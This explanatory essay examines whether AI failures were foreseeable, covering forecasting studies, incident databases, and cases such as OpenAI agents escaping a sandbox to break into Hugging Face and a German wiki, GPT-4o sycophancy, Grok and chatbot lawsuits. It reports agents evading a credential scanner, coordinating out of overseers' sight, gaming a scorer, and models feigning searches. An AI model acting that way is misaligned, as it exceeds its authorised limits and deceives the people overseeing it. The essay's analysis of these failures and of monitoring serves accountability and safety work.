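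Leading general-purpose models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that predicted the effects of their own training scored 0.45. A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80 on five stronger models that it had not seen. In that system, an AI model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly the data encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure usually appears and how often the model being trained already shows it.

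The improvement is useful but modest. The failures appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases, so always predicting 22 per cent would give an average squared error of about 0.172. The purpose-built system's error was 0.134, about a fifth lower. Its formula relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings, breadth, so it was probably better at identifying data that would cause general damage than at predicting which failure would follow. The datasets also had only 1,000 examples each, and Chen and colleagues left for future work any failures that nobody has named.

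This affects what the law would expect a developer to know. A developer that asked a leading model about its training data in 2026 would have received predictions little better than chance. With the better forecaster, it would often have had a warning, so the same failure could become foreseeable as tools improve.

### Forecasting how often a failure will happen

Forecasters do better when they already know which failure to look for. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic argued, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, that a larger model's average performance was predictable but its particular abilities were not. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, while the largest usually could. Researchers have since tried to predict particular behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models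 work internally, describes one method in which researchers give weaker models extra training on a task. This makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would, and researchers can use the size of that shift to estimate when the ability will appear without the extra training.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures too rare to show up in a test. They estimate the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, even when it is tiny, and then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

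Suppose a tester runs the scheduling agent many times on each patient record. The worst of 100 records produces a misranking once in 10,000 runs, and the worst of 1,000 records does so once in 1,000 runs. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so multiplying the number of records by ten shrank the logarithm by a quarter. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm tends to keep shrinking by the same fraction with each tenfold increase. The next logarithms would be −2.25 and about −1.69, so the agent would misrank the worst of 10,000 records about once in 180 runs, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 49. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 records only once would probably have seen no misranking.

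The team tried this on requests for help with making dangerous substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A tenfold error may be tolerable for deciding whether a danger needs attention, but it is too large for Learned Hand's formula, where a hospital's duty to pay for a doctor could depend on whether the chance of harm is 1 in 50 or 1 in 500. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones. If the tester's records include no transferred patients, the forecast will completely miss the agent's trouble with free-text notes.

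Before a release, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. They count how often it misbehaves, then count again in real use after the release. Their study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Where it could be compared with OpenAI's older tests, the simulation was right 92 per cent of the time and the older tests 54 per cent. It did less well at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many of the rates hardly changed.

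The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. OpenAI's staff had finalized the forecast before they looked at the results, so the surprise is well documented. But they already knew about calculator hacking from an earlier model, so they had foreseen the failure and only underestimated how common it would be. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix.

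Outsiders can make rougher forecasts of the same kind. The team's estimates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent private data. An independent expert could therefore give a court some idea of which failures a developer should have expected from a chatbot, without relying on the developer's forecasts. Nobody has yet shown that public data works as well for agents.

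### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking, which appeared in GPT-5.1, was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT across the four releases. They report that an automated search through simulated conversations would have found it before release, but they ran the search afterwards, knowing there was something to find, and they call the result limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, they predicted in advance that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and their search of real conversations found none.

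A simulation has little chance of finding the rarest failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing it. If the model then has 100 million conversations with the public, about ten people will encounter it.

Developers can also look for unknown failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI models to search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and then to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. In one, a user asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

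Sheahan thinks some failures will inevitably appear only in real use, but the simulation study suggests that developers can catch at least some of them earlier. Searching for unhappy users also works only if the person harmed is talking to the model. A heart patient whom the scheduling agent moves down the list never talks to the agent and may not know that her place has changed.

### Comparing incidents with earlier lists

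Databases of AI incidents can be used to check whether the harms that occurred were of kinds that people had already described. Rao and colleagues, whose study of model cards compared what developers and researchers warn about, also sorted 869 incidents into seven broad types. Bias and toxic content made up 44 per cent of developers' warnings and system failures made up 37 per cent, but together these two types accounted for 51 per cent of the incidents. The table shows four of the other types, as shares of each source's total.

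| Type of risk | Developers' warnings | Researchers' list | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers rarely mentioned malicious use, although it caused more than a fifth of the incidents. Researchers had described that risk at length, so a developer could hardly call it unforeseeable.

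The comparison does not prove that people predicted the incidents. The researchers' list dates from 2024, and many of the incidents happened earlier, so the researchers may have based some entries on them. The seven types also cover every incident, so no incident could count as a type that nobody had listed.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of incidents from the news, uses narrower types, but six of them still account for about 76 per cent of its incidents. The most common, at 20 per cent, is "lack of capability or robustness". The heart patient's death would count as one of these, but the label is no more useful for choosing a precaution than "the agent will make mistakes". Journalists may also find familiar harms easier to recognise and report, which would make the share of known types look larger than it is.

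*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed in filings to US investors. In 45 per cent of cases, at least one company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident. In another 5 per cent, a company first disclosed it in its next regular filing, and in the remaining 50 per cent, no company had disclosed it by then. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 62 per cent of system failures, but for only 1 per cent of harms to society such as disinformation. Tesla had done so for 93 per cent of its incidents, mostly because it had long warned about accidents involving its driver-assistance features.

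These figures do not measure foresight directly, since companies can leave out harms that would not affect investors. However, nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI that would have done little to help prevent the incident. The trend is more informative. The share of incidents whose type a company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. Companies have increasingly disclosed types of failure that they might once have said they had never considered.

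### Expecting a surprise

Some critics think that even OpenAI's long-running model did nothing surprising. In his reply to OpenAI's report, Mowshowitz praised the company for pausing the model and publishing the details, but called the model's behaviour "the most classic alignment failure of all". He pointed to two well-known essays, both more than a decade old, about machines that carry out a request in ways the person never wanted. He also cited instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will have similar reasons to seek access and get around restrictions.

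That prediction was specific enough to act on. A developer that took it seriously would have expected a more persistent model to try to leave its sandbox, and would have tested the sandbox against such a model before relying on it. A general prediction that training will have strange results deserves less credit for anticipating emergent misalignment, because almost any strange result would have fitted it. Many older warnings described machines with alien and inscrutable goals, whereas the model in that experiment behaved more like a cartoon villain.

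Mowshowitz and OpenAI can both be right, because he means the category of failure and OpenAI means the particular behaviours that its tests missed. No one could have predicted from the old essays or OpenAI's tests that the model would split a credential in two to get past a scanner. Once that had happened, though, OpenAI had its own warning that a persistent model would look for gaps in its safeguards. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI mostly added monitoring and patched particular weaknesses without removing the model's tendency to look for them. If he is right, the next escape should not be a surprise, even if it uses a new method.

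A developer can also estimate how often new kinds of misbehaviour will surprise it. If one in four releases has brought a significant new kind, the developer could put the chance at 1 in 4 per release, though four releases are very little evidence. At that rate, the chance of at least one in the next eight releases is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90 per cent, so the developer should plan for a new kind of failure even though it cannot say which kind.

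Releasing a system gradually is one such precaution, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the fault. Suppose the scheduling agent has an unknown fault that harms 1 patient in 5,000, and that its developer needs ten days after the first case to find the cause and switch the agent off. If 500 hospitals each schedule 50 patients a day, the fault harms five patients a day, or about 50 before the developer stops it. If the developer starts with ten hospitals, the first case will take ten days to appear on average, and the fault will harm about two patients in all. But the other 490 hospitals have to wait, and if the agent is better than the schedulers it replaces, patients will die because of the delay. The trial should therefore last no longer than it takes to find faults this common.

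The trial will work only if someone notices the first case and has the authority to stop the agent. OpenAI's report recommends a similar combination of limited release, monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a release. A developer may truthfully say that it could not have predicted the fault, but if it knew all this and still released the agent everywhere at once, with no quick way to switch it off, that would help to explain only the first of the 50 deaths.

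## What developers said first and what their later reports showed

A developer's own reports can sometimes show how much it knew before a failure. Forecasting studies cannot, because the answer depends on what particular people saw at the time. After several well-known failures, the company responsible published an account detailed enough to compare with its first statement. The best of these accounts let a reader follow a warning from the people who noticed something to the people who decided what to do about it.

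These cases all became known because they went wrong. They can show how a company lost or overruled a warning, but not how often similar warnings turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a developer's security staff investigate 200 alerts about test runs in a year, let every run continue, and are right 199 times. Investigators will reconstruct the one mistake hour by hour, and nobody will publish anything about the other 199 decisions.

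### The Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, five weeks after its first statement, OpenAI published a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face. The models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. They ran as agents, thousands at a time, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. The table shows what OpenAI's staff saw and did, according to the report.

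| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The report does not say |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board and moving through the network | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5–6 July | Signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of an internal software system | Rebuilt the system, blocked the known flaws and told the software's maker |
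| 7 July | Nothing new | Resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that an attacker had broken in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert, then evidence linking the models to the break-in | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

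The warnings became more specific over time. By 27 June the responders knew which test was involved and that its agents were exchanging messages and moving through OpenAI's network. The agents were already doing inside OpenAI much of what they would do at Hugging Face two weeks later, so the responders didn't need to forecast this behaviour.

OpenAI found other signs in its records only afterwards. The report's timeline lists 18 events between 20 April and 29 June, and OpenAI does not say that anyone noticed most of them at the time. On 26 May, for example, agents in an unrelated research project used the exposed credentials of Hugging Face users to write to the site. That entry is relevant to what OpenAI should have found out, but it does not prove that the company knew.

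The clearest evidence of a lost warning concerns the message board. Responders knew about it on 27 June, but on 5 and 6 July, according to the same report, neither its existence nor its significance was "apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The leaders then treated the July intrusion as a software fault. They fixed the fault, and the rebuilding happened to erase the message board, but the agents set up a new one within two days of the tests resuming. This episode fits Mowshowitz's complaint that OpenAI patches weaknesses without removing a model's tendency to look for them.

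The decision of 27 June is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts it among the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. But ExploitGym tests how well models can hack, so an alert about agents probing a network may have looked to the on-call staff like the test working as planned. OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, so it is unclear whether they misunderstood what they saw or accepted the risk.

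OpenAI does seem to have been surprised that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it was still asking Hugging Face whether its data was safe, which would have been an odd question if OpenAI had known it was the source of the attack.

### From "unprecedented" to "should have"

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI said it ran its tests in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the episode "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The statement did not mention the events of late May, 27 June or 5 July, but these omissions are weak evidence of denial because OpenAI had made the connection to Hugging Face only the day before the statement. In early August, OpenAI staff disclosed at the Black Hat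 security conference that the activity had begun in May.

The August report replaced "unprecedented" with a narrower claim, that this was the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. That may well be true, and even the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) called the scenario "unprecedented" in a critical letter. But Axios noted that, in the weeks after the break-in, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. If any of those cases happened before July, OpenAI's was only the first to become publicly known.

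OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have". The difference matters because "should" comes close to the legal test for constructive knowledge, while "could" means only that an earlier response was possible. The post also admits that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident, but its timeline of 16 events leaves out the late-May sighting and the decision of 27 June.

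Both accounts appeal to hindsight, which is a fair defence of the on-call staff, who could not know what would happen in July. But it does not adequately explain why the leaders had not heard about the message board, since nobody needed to know the outcome to pass on what the responders had found.

The report also attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", meaning impossible tasks, models that kept trying, and messages that drew models away from their goals. It is hard to accept that this combination was rare. ExploitGym had said that some of its exercises might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. If OpenAI assigned the exercises evenly among 20,000 agents, about 4,400 would get one of those 198. OpenAI had deliberately trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It had not planned or been told about the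 message board, but a team had seen it in late May. The combination may still have been unexpected, because perhaps nobody had put the three facts together.

OpenAI had identified the general danger in its own safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that the policy requires safeguards against models that behave unpredictably or deceptively in heavy internal use, once OpenAI rates them as highly capable. Some experts doubted that the company had properly implemented them. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning its models write as they work on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. One agent, considering the attack on Hugging Face, wrote in its reasoning "This is arguably unauthorized" and then concluded that the goal was still to find the solution.

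According to the post, the monitoring OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI improved this monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, so its success on the same incident is weak evidence of what the earlier version would have caught.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also gave access to three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of unpaid work at the company. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

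OpenAI said in July that the models were trying to steal the test's solutions. The three researchers later found that the agents could already produce the required answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. The first public explanation was therefore partly wrong about the motive, though there is no evidence that OpenAI knew this in July.

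The researchers could say very little about the earlier warnings because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the incidents during training, the effectiveness of safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. Almost everything the public knows about who saw what in late May and on 27 June therefore comes from the company.

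OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although they were allowed to say whether anything important was missing. There was so much material that they had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Critics thought the terms too restrictive. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that such groups need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access. The worry is reasonable, and a longer investigation with access to staff emails would have been much more useful. But the researchers said what they could not check, which helps readers avoid reading too much into their report.

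Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress from Texas, asked for some of the missing information. In a letter of 2 September, he complained that OpenAI had not told him how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised limits (Casar, 2026). A long list of harmless events would make the decision of 27 June easier to understand, but it would also make the company's general control over its models look worse.

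Casar also asked about unauthorised internet access. In its reply of 31 August, OpenAI acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them. Four days later, outsiders described one of them in detail.

### The wiki incident

On 4 September, a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a nearly abandoned German website for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers found about 17,000 posts on a site that had received some 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to share answers to timed tests, under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher".

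The posts began on 24 May. A volunteer moderator noticed them on 2 June and started deleting them, and activity increased sharply from 16 June, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. On 21 June somebody using an IP address on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site as a person would. The edits stopped the next day, except for a final burst in early July.

The researchers inferred that this visitor was an OpenAI employee investigating the posts. If they were right, someone at the company knew six days before the alert of 27 June that agents were coordinating on an unauthorised message board. This would have been a valuable warning for the people deciding whether the ExploitGym run could continue. The evidence is circumstantial, but the timing would otherwise be quite a coincidence.

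OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters reported it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. That account would fit the June visit if a research team knew first and senior officials heard later. OpenAI has not said when anyone learned of it. The European Commission confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but, as Nolan reports, would not give the date, which would at least show how early OpenAI considered the episode worth reporting to a regulator.

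OpenAI explained its silence by saying that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" to cover in scientific publications, while it handled the Hugging Face break-in under its security incident procedure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction, because only the break-in had security consequences for another company.

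The distinction may also help explain how the earlier warnings got lost, because it sorts incidents by the damage they do, and a harmless incident can give the clearest warning of a harmful one. In both cases, agents meant to work separately found a place to leave messages and used it to cheat. A security team told only about incidents with victims would not have learned this from the wiki. Hospitals have the same problem with near misses. If the scheduling agent moves an urgent patient down the list and a nurse moves her back up, nobody is hurt, and the people who investigate deaths may never hear about the error.

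A less charitable explanation is that OpenAI knew the wiki would be embarrassing. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI's denial covered only pressure from its lawyers. Even if the employees are right, that would be concealing an incident, not falsely calling it unforeseeable. But concealment makes later claims of surprise harder to check. Readers who saw "unprecedented" in July would have judged the word differently had they known that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on someone else's website in June.

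OpenAI may also have been unaware of much of what its agents had done. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that outside researchers had found further affected sites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers who kept finding more. The company promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour and now lists incidents on a public page.

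### Testers who thought GPT-4o felt "off"

An earlier OpenAI case is simpler because the people who made the decision had received the warning. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and support their bad ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model's flattery has since featured in lawsuits over ChatGPT.

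Sycophancy was already a well-known danger. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, had shown that leading AI assistants often told people what they wanted to hear, and that training on human preferences was probably part of the cause. OpenAI's published rules for its models also prohibited sycophancy. The internal warning was much vaguer. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly "off", but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy.

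Altman's first public comment, on 27 April, was that recent updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, and that fixes were coming. On 2 May, a week after the release, OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the standard tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had liked the new version. The company had trusted those results over its testers' less favourable impressions, and now called that the wrong decision. It also disclosed that none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

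The testers' remark was weak evidence by itself. Suppose 5 per cent of updates have a serious fault, and testers say something feels off about 90 per cent of the faulty ones and 50 per cent of the good ones. The remark would then raise the chance of a serious fault from 5 per cent to only about 9 per cent. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have such doubts about updates that turn out well.

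But OpenAI had a second reason to check. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People tend to like agreement, and Sharma and colleagues had already linked sycophancy to training on human preferences. A developer that starts rewarding a model for pleasing users should test it for sycophancy, and researchers had published suitable tests. Running them would have taken very little effort compared with withdrawing the update, so the harm was foreseeable even if nobody at OpenAI predicted how bad it would be.

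The managers' surprise was probably real, since they would hardly have released an update they expected to withdraw within days. OpenAI did not use that surprise as an excuse, and promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release even when other results looked good.

### Tay and Bing

In March 2016 Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and took it down within a day after users got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages. Peter Lee, the executive responsible, wrote two days after the launch that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this particular attack. By his account, the company had foreseen this kind of harm but not how users would cause it. Lee also mentioned XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that had talked with about 40 million people in China. Microsoft was sincere in taking confidence from XiaoIce,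 but that chatbot had been tested under different conditions.

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him. Microsoft responded that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that people were using it for entertainment in a way the company "didn't fully envision". But in November 2022 a user had complained on Microsoft's support forum about rude replies from a test version of the chatbot, then called Sydney. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the model, had also warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot too quickly. The user's warning seems to have been lost, since there is no sign that anyone senior read the forum post. OpenAI's warning is more likely to have reached the people in charge, in which case they decided to release the chatbot despite it.

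### Grok and the warnings from outside

Outsiders gave a public and unusually specific warning about Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. In August 2025 xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content. That month a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to ask for an investigation. The coalition warned that xAI was a small step away from a flood of sexual images of real people made without their consent. Its letter named the product, the harm and the likely victims, and it suggested the obvious precaution of stopping the tool from undressing people in photographs.

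In late December, users of X began asking Grok to do exactly that, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

xAI replied to journalists' questions with an automatic message that accused the media of lying. Musk wrote on 3 January 2026 that users who made illegal content would face consequences. Several news outlets quoted an apology from Grok's account, but the chatbot had generated it in response to a user's request, so it was not evidence of what anyone at xAI thought. The company restricted image generation on X to paying customers on 9 January, and on 14 January X announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

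That day Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. He added that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do "something unexpected". This claim of surprise is weak. Many of the requests simply asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini, which takes no hacking, and the coalition had predicted the abuse more than four months earlier. Its letter was dated and specific, so the prediction can't be dismissed as hindsight.

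The coalition addressed its letter to regulators, so the people in charge at xAI may not have read it. But the press covered the letter, and a company that sells a tool for making sexual images can be expected to notice complaints about that tool. CNN reported in January, citing an unnamed source, that Musk had objected to restrictions on Grok's image generator in a meeting some weeks earlier. If the report is right, someone had probably raised the risk inside the company, and the abuse resulted from a choice about how much to restrict the product.

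xAI did not say in its January statements what its staff had expected or who had approved the feature, so it is harder to tell than with OpenAI whether the company lost a warning or is denying one. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the dates and decisions that its critics now use against it, and so, to a lesser extent, does Microsoft for admitting its oversight with Tay. Comparing the companies by how many missed warnings they have admitted would be unfair, since a company could improve its score by publishing less. Internal messages would show what xAI's managers knew, but such messages usually become public only when someone sues.

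## What court records show about claims of surprise

Some court records are much better evidence than others of what a company knew. The complaint sets out the plaintiffs' allegations, and in the answer the defendant admits or denies them and lists its defences. Neither document proves anything by itself. Better evidence comes later, from discovery and sworn testimony. Most lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots have not reached that stage, but a jury has decided a case about Tesla's driver-assistance software.

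Companies in these cases rarely argue only that no one could have predicted the harm. They also argue that they had no legal duty to act, or that they did not cause it. News reports tend to describe all three defences as a denial of responsibility, though only the first is about what could have been predicted. The developer of the hospital's scheduling agent could use any of the three.

| Defence | What it would mean in the hospital case | What would refute it |
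|---|---|---|
| "We could not foresee it" | No reasonable developer would have expected the agent to misrank urgent patients | Proof that careful developers were already testing for this fault |
| "We had no duty to act" | The developer sold software to a hospital and owed its patients nothing | A ruling that such developers owe patients reasonable care |
| "We did not cause it" | The patient would have died even if she had been operated on in time | A cardiologist's evidence that a prompt operation would probably have saved her |

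A company can win by arguing that it owed no duty or did not cause the harm, even if its own staff predicted the harm in writing. The no-duty defence does overlap with a claim that the harm was unforeseeable, because most US courts consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists.

### Adam Raine and "unforeseeable use"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design, failure to warn and negligence. It alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 and told it about his suicidal thoughts that autumn. It also alleges that ChatGPT validated those thoughts and later gave him information about methods.

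OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's claim that the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". These are different claims, and by joining them with "and/or", OpenAI avoids choosing between them.

Other parts of OpenAI's defence make "unforeseeable" hard to believe. OpenAI pointed out that its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, so it had already thought of that use. It also counted more than 100 occasions on which ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources or people he trusted, so it evidently expected some users to be suicidal and wanted ChatGPT to respond to them. OpenAI could still make the narrower and more plausible claim that it did not foresee one user continuing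 for months despite those responses.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, a safety report on the model that ChatGPT was then using, is relevant to that narrower claim. OpenAI published it on 8 August 2024, about a month before Adam allegedly began using ChatGPT. In a section on emotional reliance, OpenAI reported that users in early testing had written things like "This is our last day together", which suggested that they were forming a bond with the model. OpenAI thought these cases looked harmless but wanted to know what would happen over longer periods. It also warned that a model that remembers details about a user could create "over-reliance and dependence", and promised further study. The card also lists self-harm among the subjects its outside testers covered.

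The card is therefore a prior warning that users might come to depend on the model emotionally, but not that a dependent user would get help with suicide. The section is mostly about the model's new voice feature, and OpenAI also thought that lonely people might benefit. But OpenAI had identified both emotional dependence and self-harm as risks, and a careful developer might have asked what would happen if a user had both problems. An obvious precaution would have been to test whether the model's safeguards still worked after weeks of intimate conversation. What OpenAI did about its promise in the eight months before Adam died would be better evidence than the card.

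Adam's parents go further, alleging that OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite knowing that features encouraging emotional reliance would endanger minors, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of their complaint. The card alone cannot prove that OpenAI actually knew this.

OpenAI's main argument is about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", because he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before using it. He had also told it that people ignored his cries for help. If true, this strengthens OpenAI's case on causation but weakens any claim of surprise, since a user who describes years of suicidal thoughts is plainly at risk.

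The 100 referrals also help both sides. They suggest that OpenAI had taken some care, but also that its software had repeatedly detected signs of danger. A court would need to read ChatGPT's other replies to judge how much care the referrals represent. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check those replies.

The phrase "unforeseeable use" shows which argument OpenAI's lawyers wanted to keep available, and it would be unfair to treat it as a considered statement of what the company believed. Defendants routinely plead every available defence because they may lose any they leave out, and US courts allow defences that contradict each other. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists several others that OpenAI raised, including a general denial, comparative fault (that Adam was partly to blame) and Section 230,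 a law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. An executive who testified that nobody at the company had imagined a suicidal teenager using ChatGPT this way would be making a much stronger claim of surprise, and would risk a perjury charge if it was a lie.

OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents after the family sued, according to Insurance Journal (2025). These changes suggest that OpenAI could have taken more precautions earlier, but not that a reasonable company would have seen the need for them in 2024. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, partly because allowing this would discourage companies from making them.

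### The shooting at Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes her allegation that ChatGPT, and therefore OpenAI, "should have realized" that the suspected gunman's messages, taken together, would lead to mass casualties.

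In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. The first argument is a claim of surprise about a particular person, which is easier to defend than a claim that nobody could foresee a violent user.

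Joshi's "should have realized" is an allegation of constructive knowledge. ChatGPT processed the messages, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI read them. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in a report carried by PBS, that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available from public sources. If each question looked ordinary, only a system that examined them together could have flagged them. The court may therefore have to consider whether a careful chatbot company would have had such a system in April 2025, and whether the system would have distinguished this user from others who asked about guns.

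Joshi also said in a statement that OpenAI "knew this would happen" because it had happened before. Only events before April 2025 can support that claim. The Tumbler Ridge shooting came ten months later, so it is not evidence of what OpenAI should have known then, although anyone hearing the Florida case now may find it hard to ignore.

### The account that OpenAI banned

OpenAI employees read messages from the Tumbler Ridge shooter before the attack. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*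 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to tell the police. The company banned the account but did not report it, and she opened another.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for going to the police. By OpenAI's account, its staff considered the danger and decided that the evidence was too weak, which is not a claim that the shooting was unforeseeable. The staff may have thought a shooting was possible without expecting one.

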